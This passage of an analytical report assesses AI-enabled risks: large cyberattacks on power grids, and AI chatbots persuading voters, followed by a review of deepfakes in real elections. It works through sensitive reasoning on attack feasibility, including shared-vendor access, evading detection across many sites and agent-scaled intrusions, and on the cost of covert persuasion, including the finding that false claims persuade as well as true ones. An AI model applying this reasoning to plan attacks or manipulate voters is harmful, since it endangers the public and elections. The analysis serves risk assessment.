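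The estimate of the five-year loss is hard to judge. Factories can often make up a few days of lost production, and the American economy grew unusually fast in the quarter that included the 2003 blackout. But a one-day blackout is weak evidence about a three-week one, in which fuel for emergency generators may run out and water supplies may fail.

The engineering assumptions are more doubtful. In the first two versions, the hackers damage 50 generators, about a tenth of the region's capacity. Most undamaged power stations could restart within about a day, and reserve capacity could cover part of the missing tenth. The blackout lasts for weeks in the scenario partly because electricity companies are reluctant to reconnect their equipment until they know what damaged the generators. There is some precedent for such caution. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United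 States, shut its pipeline for several days after criminals attacked its office computers, although they had not reached the equipment that ran the pipeline. But over three weeks, electricity companies would come under enormous pressure to reconnect.

According to the same news report, the attack was technologically possible and fell within the once-in-200-years risk that insurers should prepare for. That level is a planning standard, and nobody could have measured how often such an attack happens. Lloyd's published the scenario five months before the attack in Ukraine, so it had no precedent to work from.

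### Breaking equipment, or keeping it switched off

GovAI's first pathway, lasting damage, would make the blackout last long enough for the attacker's purpose, since large transformers are slow to replace. There is some evidence that commands alone can wreck heavy machinery. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator through its control equipment, but they had disabled its protection beforehand. A real attacker would have to defeat that protection at many sites without anyone noticing. The intruders who struck near Kyiv in 2016 apparently tried something similar at one substation and failed.

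The second pathway does not require destroying equipment. But most of the grid survives a cascade intact, so recovery is fairly quick. Operators begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, or with a connection to a neighbouring grid, and add customers a few at a time. A half-restored grid is vulnerable because it has little spare capacity. By then, however, staff know that something is wrong, investigators are searching the networks, and crews can disconnect a substation from its remote controls and operate it by hand. To keep 100 million people without power for a week, the attacker would have to defeat these efforts repeatedly.

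Both pathways therefore require access to many sites. The American system has 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). An attacker also needs people who can break into office networks, others who understand the operational technology at each site, and power engineers who can work out which combination of failures would spread. All of them have to avoid detection until the work is complete.

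The more sites an attacker needs, the harder it is to stay undetected at all of them. Suppose an attacker needs 50 sites and has a 95% chance of staying undetected at each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of keeping all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The attacker could compensate by breaking into 70 sites and accepting the loss of a few. But if one discovery makes every utility search its systems, the attacker must stay undetected at all 70, and the chance of that is below 3%. Utilities share warnings, although they can be slow to recognise an attack, as at the smaller Polish heat plant.

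Shared equipment makes an attack easier. If one company manages batteries or solar farms for hundreds of owners, an intruder in its systems may be able to reach all of those sites without breaking into each one. An attacker could then need to break into only one or two targets instead of dozens, which would require much less coordination. The number of connected sites is also growing. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that the grid's expansion was giving adversaries a larger surface to attack. But a grid with many small power plants loses less when any one of them stops, so the overall effect on risk depends on how many plants share a supplier.

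### The dispute over hacked appliances

Attackers might use customers' appliances instead of targeting the utilities. In simulations for *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University found that someone who controlled enough internet-connected air conditioners and heaters could change demand suddenly enough to destabilise a grid. In some simulations, the failure spread until most customers had lost power.

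A year later Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They simulated attacks on a detailed model of a large North American grid, including its protective equipment. The equipment contained most of the attacks by disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. Part of the grid could still split off, but they judged a complete blackout very difficult to cause.

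In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Tohid Shekari, Cardenas and Raheem Beyah found that an attacker who knew the condition of the grid could do much more harm than one who switched appliances at random. Causing that much harm would therefore take specialist knowledge, which hacked appliances had seemed to make unnecessary. The Spanish collapse is also a reason not to rely too heavily on built-in protection. All three papers assume that the attacker already controls a very large number of appliances, which nobody has publicly shown on a real grid.

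Writers on AI risk sometimes make a stronger claim. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, states that hackers could use digital thermostats to create power surges that burn out transformers. The three simulation papers are about whether a grid stays stable when demand jumps, so they offer little evidence that transformers would burn out. If protection works as Huang and his colleagues expect, the likely result is a local or partial outage lasting hours, far short of GovAI's week.

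### Would a capable enough AI be more dangerous elsewhere?

GovAI argues that an AI able to help low-skilled attackers cause $100 billion in damage through the power grid would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. Whether this is right depends on how much the AI would have to improve the attackers' abilities.

Halstead and Righetti use a scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND. A well-known criminal group can do what ten experienced professionals could do in several months with up to $1 million. A leading cyber state such as North Korea or Iran can do what 100 people could do in a year with $10 million. They put about five states at the top level, equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. GovAI thinks the strongest states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack. For a criminal group to match them, AI would have to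 do the work of nearly a thousand people in very different fields.

An AI that could do that would also be good at simpler forms of attack. Halstead and Righetti studied worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. The main obstacle they identify is finding and exploiting a serious flaw in very widely used software. They estimate that a worst-case version of NotPetya could plausibly have cost around $100 billion, ten times as much as the real one. A group that only wanted to cause expensive damage would therefore have an easier option than attacking the grid. The worm estimate is also a better comparison for Dario Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

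The inference is sound for AI with broad abilities, but it could fail in other cases. A state might train a model on confidential engineering data, making it unusually good at attacking control equipment and ordinary at everything else. Defenders could also change the order in which the dangers appear, because software companies may use AI to fix flaws in office computers within days, while utilities keep some control equipment for decades and can only update it when they shut something down. Terrorists who want to black out cities may also not accept a worm as a substitute, even if it costs the victims just as much.

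### What holds states back

AI might make an attack cheaper or faster for the strongest states without making it newly possible. GovAI considers the effect on risk unclear because these states seem unwilling to launch such an attack outside active conflict. The United States has said since 2011 that it may answer a hostile act in cyberspace with military force, and a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would give it a very strong reason to do so.

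Past attacks mostly fit the idea that fear of retaliation deters states from attacking power grids. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid during a conflict with Ukraine, and the reported American operation in Venezuela was part of a military raid on a much weaker country. The attack on Poland fits less well. British ministers blamed Russia's security service for this destructive attack on a NATO member with which Russia was not at war, and they responded with sanctions. Fear of retaliation may therefore limit the size of an attack more than it prevents one.

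*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a state prepares to cut power to about one million American customers during a future crisis. The state aims to cause billions of dollars in losses, but not enough damage to trigger unequivocal retaliation. At Dragos and Brattle's figure of $390 per customer per day, the outage would have to last about five days to cost $2 billion.

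An attack of that size, meant to cause a limited blackout, could cause a regional one if the attacking state misjudged the condition of the grid.

Deterrence is weaker still against groups without territory to defend. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that small non-state groups may be more willing than governments to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. Such groups probably lack the ability to cause a large blackout today, but if AI gave it to them, some would have little reason to hold back. This supports GovAI's view that uplift for weaker attackers deserves more concern, at least if they do lack that ability today.

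### A warning level of $10 billion

GovAI regards $10 billion grid attacks as qualitatively easier and suggests they could provide more useful thresholds for safeguards. The arithmetic supports this. At $143 per person-day, $10 billion equals 70 million person-days without power, or 10 million people for a week, or half the population of the United States for about ten hours. The ten-hour outage would require one cascade 1.4 to 2.8 times as large as the accidental 2003 blackout, measured in person-days, but no broken transformers or struggle to keep the power off.

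It would still be about 1,000 times as large as the 2015 attack in Ukraine. To trigger a huge cascade deliberately, attackers would also have to find a grid in bad condition or put it in that state first. This is "easier" only compared with something nobody has come close to doing.

Commercial estimates put some attacks in this range. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* reports a model by the London security firm Centrii in which an attack on Texas's batteries affects 30 million people and costs $12 billion to $65 billion. At GovAI's price, the lower figure would require all 30 million to go without power for about 3 days, and the higher figure about 15 days. The higher figure is hard to accept without an explanation of why recovery would take two weeks or why each day would cost so much more. Centrii also has a commercial interest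 in the subject.

The main advantage of a lower threshold is earlier warning. By the time a model could help someone cause $100 billion in damage through the grid, it will probably already be dangerous in some other way, so a grid threshold set at that level would add no warning. A $10 billion threshold could apply while defenders still have time to prepare. The disadvantage is a greater risk that a developer restricts a useful model over an attack that almost no one could yet carry out. California's $1 billion threshold would strengthen both effects.

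### Thousands of agents

If coordination is what limits attackers, AI agents look like an obvious way around it. Copies of one model can share the same knowledge of networks, control equipment and power engineering, work at night, and pass on findings in seconds. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that skilled labour has been the main constraint on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing it. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) likewise suggests that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large-scale crises merely by scaling and speeding up the tools that states already have.

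*Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a way to think about this. It estimates the human hours that a state-level attack requires, then calculates how long an AI system would take, given the number of agents, their speed and how closely people supervise them. It counts an attack as feasible if the result is between 1 and 100 days. A simplified version that leaves out supervision is:

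days needed = days of unavoidable waiting + hours of work ÷ (24 × number of agents × speed relative to a person)

In a year, 100 specialists working 2,000 hours each would put in 200,000 hours, which 1,000 agents working at human speed around the clock would finish in just over eight days. A thousand specialists working for two years would put in 4 million hours, which would take 10,000 agents about 17 days. Criminal groups now lack the labour that states have, but on these numbers, closing that gap would depend largely on computing power.

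The calculation assumes that agents can do all the work and divide it neatly among themselves. But an attacker may have to wait for an employee to log in, for maintenance at a plant or for a week of very high demand, and adding agents would not shorten the wait. If the waiting takes 60 days, 10,000 agents need 77 days in total, and 100,000 agents still need 62. More agents would also produce more activity for defenders to notice. And since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, a wrong belief about one type of controller could ruin the attack at every site that uses it. Human teams can practise on a replica substation, but neither they nor agents can rehearse the collapse of a whole grid, so both would have to rely on simulations that may be wrong.

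Defenders can run agents too, although the costs may favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that the most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot of computation. Defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on a small part. This advantage matters less for the $100 billion scenario than for a single break-in, because an attacker who needs hundreds of sites has to pay to attack each one.

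Agents could therefore remove much of the coordination limit during preparation, when the work consists of reading, searching and writing software. They would help less once the blackout begins. In the pathway without lasting damage, the attacker has to spend a week stopping thousands of engineers from restoring the grid by hand.

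## Experiments on whether AI can change voters' minds

AI's ability to persuade voters is easier to test than its ability to cause a blackout, because researchers can repeat experiments on paid volunteers. In 2025 and 2026 they published results from well over 100,000 people. Most of this work measures the persuasion effect, the middle term in the formula for a shift in the vote, and finds that AI is now very persuasive. Far fewer researchers have studied exposure, which is probably the harder problem for anyone who wants to swing an election.

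### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate a political statement, often on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Software then randomly assigns each person to a group. The persuasion group chats with an AI that argues for a position, while the control group chats about something unrelated to politics or watches an unrelated video. Afterwards everyone rates the same statement again, and the researchers subtract the control group's average change from the persuasion group's.

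Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 54 among people who talked to the persuasive AI, and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The effect is 14 minus 1, or 13 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, and subtracting the control group's change removes any shift caused by answering the same question twice.

Headline figures are hard to compare because a "point" can mean two different things. Some researchers report the average movement along the scale, while others report the change in the percentage of people who support the position. A voter who moves from 20 to 33 on the scale and one who moves from 45 to 58 have both shifted by 13 points, but only the second has gone from opposing the position to supporting it. Converting one measure into the other requires the individual answers.

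An average also doesn't show whose beliefs changed or when. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief again after every message from an AI. About half of a small sample barely changed their ratings. The rest shifted substantially early on, then partly reversed. If this pattern holds generally, a modest average could result from a strong effect on a minority.

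### From single messages to long conversations

The first experiments mostly tested single messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 4,829 people in total, in which AI-written arguments shifted attitudes even on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although many people had expected AI to become more dangerous once it could tailor its arguments to each reader.

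Early chatbots were also no more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he wanted undocumented immigrants to pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. Attitudes moved by 0.36 points on a five-point scale after the chat and by 0.35 after the video. In a second experiment, which used a newer model and real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds, the chatbot was again no more persuasive than the human message.

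In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger experiment in *Science* on what makes some models more persuasive than others. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes its results. Nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect, but training a model specifically to persuade mattered more, raising the effect by up to 50%. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. This combination also made the model less accurate. An attacker with a fairly small open-weight model could therefore use training to make up some of the difference from a frontier model.

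### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with people who had a record of persuading others. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

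The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best persuader in most groups could win £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned more for each conversation in which they did well against the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten topics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against control, in points on a 0–100 scale | AI's lead, in points |
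|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with the AI's help | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a separate comparison within the second experiment, so it does not add up to the same total as the others. Under that comparison's stricter method, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points.

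As coaching, 43 of the debaters argued with the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written at each point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasion effect rose by about one point, which may have been chance. No individual did better than the AI's average. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

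The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. Normally the AI replied in less than a second, with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limit, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. A covert operator would have no reason to accept such a limit, although platforms could in principle impose one.

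The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control chat, they increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because people gave up real money, but changing one's vote is a bigger step than giving away part of a small bonus one has just received.

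### AI against campaign videos

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with campaign material, using seven newer models and 19,145 people, and this time the chatbots were more persuasive. On college fees for undocumented immigrants, they raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

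They also had a larger effect on views of the minimum wage, raising opposition to an increase by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. This second comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. The researchers instead used the video's effect from their 2025 experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

The video lasted no more than a minute, while in a typical chat the AI wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. Some of the chatbots' lead may reflect the greater attention they received. A campaign might not care why conversation works better, but getting voters to chat for seven turns is much harder than getting them to watch a one-minute advert.

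The models also differed in how much they shifted support. In a later round in November 2025, which had no human comparison group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points on average and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8.

### Why the AI wins, and whether it has to tell the truth

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it can fit into a conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

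That correlation is strong, but it comes from only 13 averages, and slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims at the same time. Chen, Kalla and Le found contrary evidence. They told half of their chatbots to rely on information and let the others use any approach, and the instruction made no difference overall. It made Claude slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also rated the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with success, but urging the reader to take some practical action was strongly associated with it.

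Both findings could be right. Going from the 54 words a person can type to several hundred may help a lot, while putting more statistics in an already long reply may add nothing. If so, AI's main advantage is that it can keep producing material, and its exact instructions matter less.

In the British experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the same for chats about election candidates. A persuader willing to lie therefore has more arguments to choose from and loses little persuasiveness, at least until a journalist or an opponent checks the claims.

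### Candidates instead of policies

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025, came closest to measuring effects on votes rather than on opinions about issues such as college fees. They ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and around the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers then paired each participant at random with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

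Vargiu and Nai report that three rounds of messages moved the Americans by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, a senior member of the research team, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", although it was larger than he would expect from a campaign advert. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. A chatbot also shifted opinions by more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

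The American result is much smaller than the 20 points for immigration policy, even allowing for the different scales. By late 2024 most Americans had held a view of Trump for nearly a decade, while few people in Massachusetts had probably thought as hard about psychedelics. AI probably persuades best where voters know least, which would make ballot measures and local races easier targets than a presidential election. The experiments suggest this pattern but were not designed to test it. The larger Canadian and Polish figures also come from people who began as opponents and had more room to move.

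Rand gave a figure closer to actual votes, the share of participants who reported a change in voting intention after the chat. It was about one in 25 in the United States and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. The experiments did not track how participants actually voted.

### How quickly the effect fades

Much of the immediate effect would fade by polling day, unless the conversation took place just before it. When Chen and colleagues contacted their participants again after five weeks, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, just over half its original size. The video's effect faded at the same rate. Measured by the share of people who supported the policy, both effects fell further, from about 13 percentage points to about 5. About a third of the effect on American candidate preference remained after a month.

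Much less of the effect remains after several months. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

It is still surprising that a single chat with a stranger has any effect after ten months, and this is some evidence that participants weren't only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that relied on such chats would have to hold most of them in the last few weeks before the election, when every other campaign is also competing for voters' attention. Repeated conversations might sustain or even strengthen the effect, but they might equally bore people, and these experiments can't show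 which.

### Distrust as a partial defence

Telling people that they are talking to a machine does little by itself to make them harder to persuade. In the 2025 college fees experiment, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human.

Suspicion of political bias is a better defence against AI persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control makes housing more affordable. ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, and the strongest version of this warning included a photograph of the head of OpenAI with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the change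 in belief by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants who had read it wrote more and argued back.

Even so, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained. More general warnings may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before the chat. One study also tested a version of the warning that explained what the AI was trying to achieve.

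Warnings of this kind cost almost nothing, but somebody has to deliver them before the conversation starts, and anyone running a covert influence operation would hide the information that makes them effective. Warnings can also do harm. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the AI was correcting errors, so the warning made people more resistant to better information.

### The price of a conversation

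All these experiments guarantee exposure, because the researchers pay people to take part. In a real campaign somebody has to find voters who are willing to talk to a chatbot about politics, and Chen and colleagues tried to measure what that costs. Their method divides the price of reaching one person by the chance that reaching them changes their mind:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ probability that it persuades

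They bought adverts on Meta's social networks inviting people to chat. The adverts cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Including five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed that one conversation in 20 would have a lasting effect, as in their survey experiment, which gives a cost of $74 per persuaded voter. That cost fell to $53 when they offered people $1 to take part, and it was $48 on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money.

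The researchers based their estimate for ordinary campaigning on YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip, which cost five cents per viewing. They assumed that an advert in real life has only 1% of the effect it has in an experiment where people must pay attention. On that assumption, persuading one voter takes 2,000 viewings and costs $100.

The comparison favours the chatbot, because the researchers reduced the advert's effect to a hundredth and did not reduce the chatbot's at all. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of 12 experts they consulted, on the grounds that real campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate them. The median expert said 14%. The assumption decides which method looks cheaper:

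| Real-world effect as a share of the experimental effect | Cost per voter persuaded by advert | Cost per voter persuaded by chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for adverts, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for adverts, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340 to $530 |

The chatbot's estimated effect should probably be reduced less than the advert's, because somebody who types replies is at least reading, whereas a YouTube viewer may not be watching. But people who answer surveys for a living are more willing to engage than people who click on an advert, and Chen and colleagues saw this difference in their own transcripts.

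The figures are also out of date, because they are based on models that only matched campaign videos, and newer models have since beaten the videos. The immediate effect on the immigration question was about one and a half times as large in 2026. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, persuading one voter would cost about $32 to $49. This is a guess, because Chen, Kalla and Le measured only the immediate effect.

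Better models can do little to reduce the main cost of these conversations, which is attracting people to take part. In the first trial, each conversation cost $3.68, of which $3.63 went on adverts to attract the person and five cents on the AI.

### A close election

In a state or small country where 5 million people vote and one candidate leads by one percentage point, or 50,000 votes, just over 25,000 voters changing sides would reverse the result, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. Persuading that many voters at $48 to $74 each would cost about $1.2 million to $1.9 million. Doing it with adverts, at $100 per voter persuaded, would cost about $2.5 million. A foreign government or a well-funded campaign could afford any of these sums.

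The number of conversations is a more serious obstacle than the money. It depends on the success rate, meaning the share of conversations that produce a switcher:

| Success rate | Basis | Conversations needed | Share of the 5 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reported change of voting intention in Canada and Poland, straight after the chat | 250,000 | 5% |
| 5% | Lasting change on an immigration policy | 500,000 | 10% |
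| 4% | Reported change of voting intention in the United States, straight after the chat | 625,000 | 12.5% |
| 1.3% | The American figure if a third of it lasts a month | 1.9 million | 38% |

The cost estimates use the 5% rate, which comes from an opinion about college fees. If the lowest rate is more accurate for candidates, the estimated cost rises to between $4.5 million and $6.9 million. Even the lowest rate may be too high, because some of the voters who report changing their intention may be moving away from the candidate the chatbot supports.

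Half a million conversations would be very hard to obtain with the methods that Chen and colleagues tried. Their paid advert reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person typed at least two messages, a rate of less than 1%. If all 5 million voters saw the advert, about 44,000 would have a conversation. At a 5% success rate, about 2,200 of them would switch, enough to reverse a lead of about 0.09 percentage points. Some elections are that close, but hardly anyone can predict which ones. Prolific would not help much either. It has about 110,000 active users in the United States, who would yield 5,500 votes across 50 states at the same success rate.

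So the price of $48 to $74 applies only to the first few thousand votes. After that, an attacker would run out of people willing to chat and would have to pay more for each additional one. Campaigns have other ways to start a conversation. In the United States they send billions of text messages each election cycle, and an AI could answer everyone who replies. AI-made adverts, like those campaigns ran in 2026, need no reply, but they lack the long exchange that made the chatbots persuasive.

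### Rivals with the same tools

The calculation assumes that only one side uses AI. If one campaign holds 500,000 conversations and its rival holds 400,000 that work equally well, the first campaign's net gain comes from the extra 100,000, which would produce 5,000 switchers at the 5% rate. The leader in the example would still win comfortably. Rival campaigns' adverts and canvassing already cancel out in much the same way, which is one reason their effects on final results tend to be small.

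The two sides' efforts would not cancel out if one side had much better access to AI. A richer campaign could buy more conversations, and a covert operator might start persuading voters before anyone noticed. Cheap persuasion could also help small campaigns that have never been able to pay for canvassers, so it isn't obvious which campaigns would benefit more. Hackenburg and colleagues point to a different source of inequality. If every campaign depends on the same few AI systems, the companies that build them can decide which positions the systems will argue for.

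Those companies could also reach voters most cheaply. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a chatbot every week, and whoever controls one would not have to buy adverts to start the conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le worry about malicious actors gaining control of systems that people have come to rely on for political information. So far few voters consult chatbots about elections, which limits how many could be influenced this way. A slant strong enough to move votes would also be difficult to hide, because anyone can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. Once voters believed that a chatbot was working for the other party, many would argue with it, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did.

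## What AI did in real elections

Researchers can often establish that a fake circulated during an election, and sometimes how many people encountered it, but they can rarely tell whether it changed the result. This is because voters are not randomly assigned to see a fake video, and the secret ballot hides how each of them voted. People who believe AI has already swung or wrecked an election usually cite one of three cases from 2023 and 2024.

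### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that software had produced the voices. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. Progressive Slovakia won 18% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won 23%. Some commentators called it the first election decided by a deepfake.

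The main evidence for this is that exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, so its defeat looked like a sudden reversal. But exit polls ask people how they have just voted, and the recording had been online for two days by then. Any effect it had was already in the answers, so the polls were wrong for some other reason. To turn a tie into a five-point lead, the recording would also have had to move 2.5% of all voters straight from one party to the other. If it persuaded one listener in 20, half of all voters would have had to hear it, and nobody has shown that it reached nearly that many. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that the attention to one recording obscured Slovaks' long-standing distrust of institutions and politicians' own role in spreading false stories.

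On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. State investigators estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Biden won with about 64% of the vote as a write-in candidate. Nobody measured how many people stayed at home because of the call, but it can't have changed the winner, since Biden received more than three times as many votes as his nearest rival. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for that rival, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to warn the country about AI. The federal communications regulator fined him $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

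Romania's case had by far the largest consequence. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most opinion polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election with 23%. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Intelligence documents that the president had declassified that week described coordinated accounts and paid influencers promoting Georgescu on TikTok. He had declared no campaign spending.

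AI probably had little to do with it. The ruling cited the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence but gave little detail of what the AI had done, and the published documents did not identify a deepfake that had swayed voters. TikTok's recommendation system, which chooses the videos each user sees, is AI in a broad sense, and the accounts apparently exploited it, but people were gaming such systems long before language models could write propaganda. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu had begun with money from a rival party, the National Liberals. Nobody knows how many votes any of this won him. Romanians voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing, and elected Nicușor Dan.

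### Seventy-eight deepfakes from 2024

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt those elections. *Don't Panic Yet*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's critical review of such predictions, quotes a forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

At the end of that year, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in Wired magazine's database of election deepfakes. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-made presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the deceivers in the other cases could have made similarly misleading material without AI at modest cost, for instance by giving a real video a false caption. They concluded that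 the supply of fakes matters less than the demand, because people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe.

The database contained only cases that journalists had noticed, so it may have missed fakes that spread through private messages. A count of cases also doesn't measure how much harm each one did. The review is now dated, because in 2024 AI-made video was fairly crude and campaigns hardly used it in their own advertising.

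### Adverts in the 2026 midterms

That changed in the American congressional and state elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made adverts in the whole 2024 campaign. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 such adverts by 4 September. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reported 220 adverts and $137 million by 11 October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave the last estimate of at least $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

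Nearly 300 adverts account for that sum, an average of a little over $600,000 each, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. The true figure is probably higher, because only 27% of the adverts in the October count carried an AI label and researchers had to find the rest through press reports and student volunteers. The reported sum is still less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking company AdImpact projected in 2025 for all political advertising in these elections.

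The Wesleyan researchers' *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Salon, 2026) describes some adverts that were realistic deepfakes of famous politicians, such as the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who appeared in at least five Republican adverts. One advert showed a Senate candidate driving a school bus full of undocumented immigrants. Others used AI only to improve the pictures or add a crowd to a scene, and looked much like ordinary adverts.

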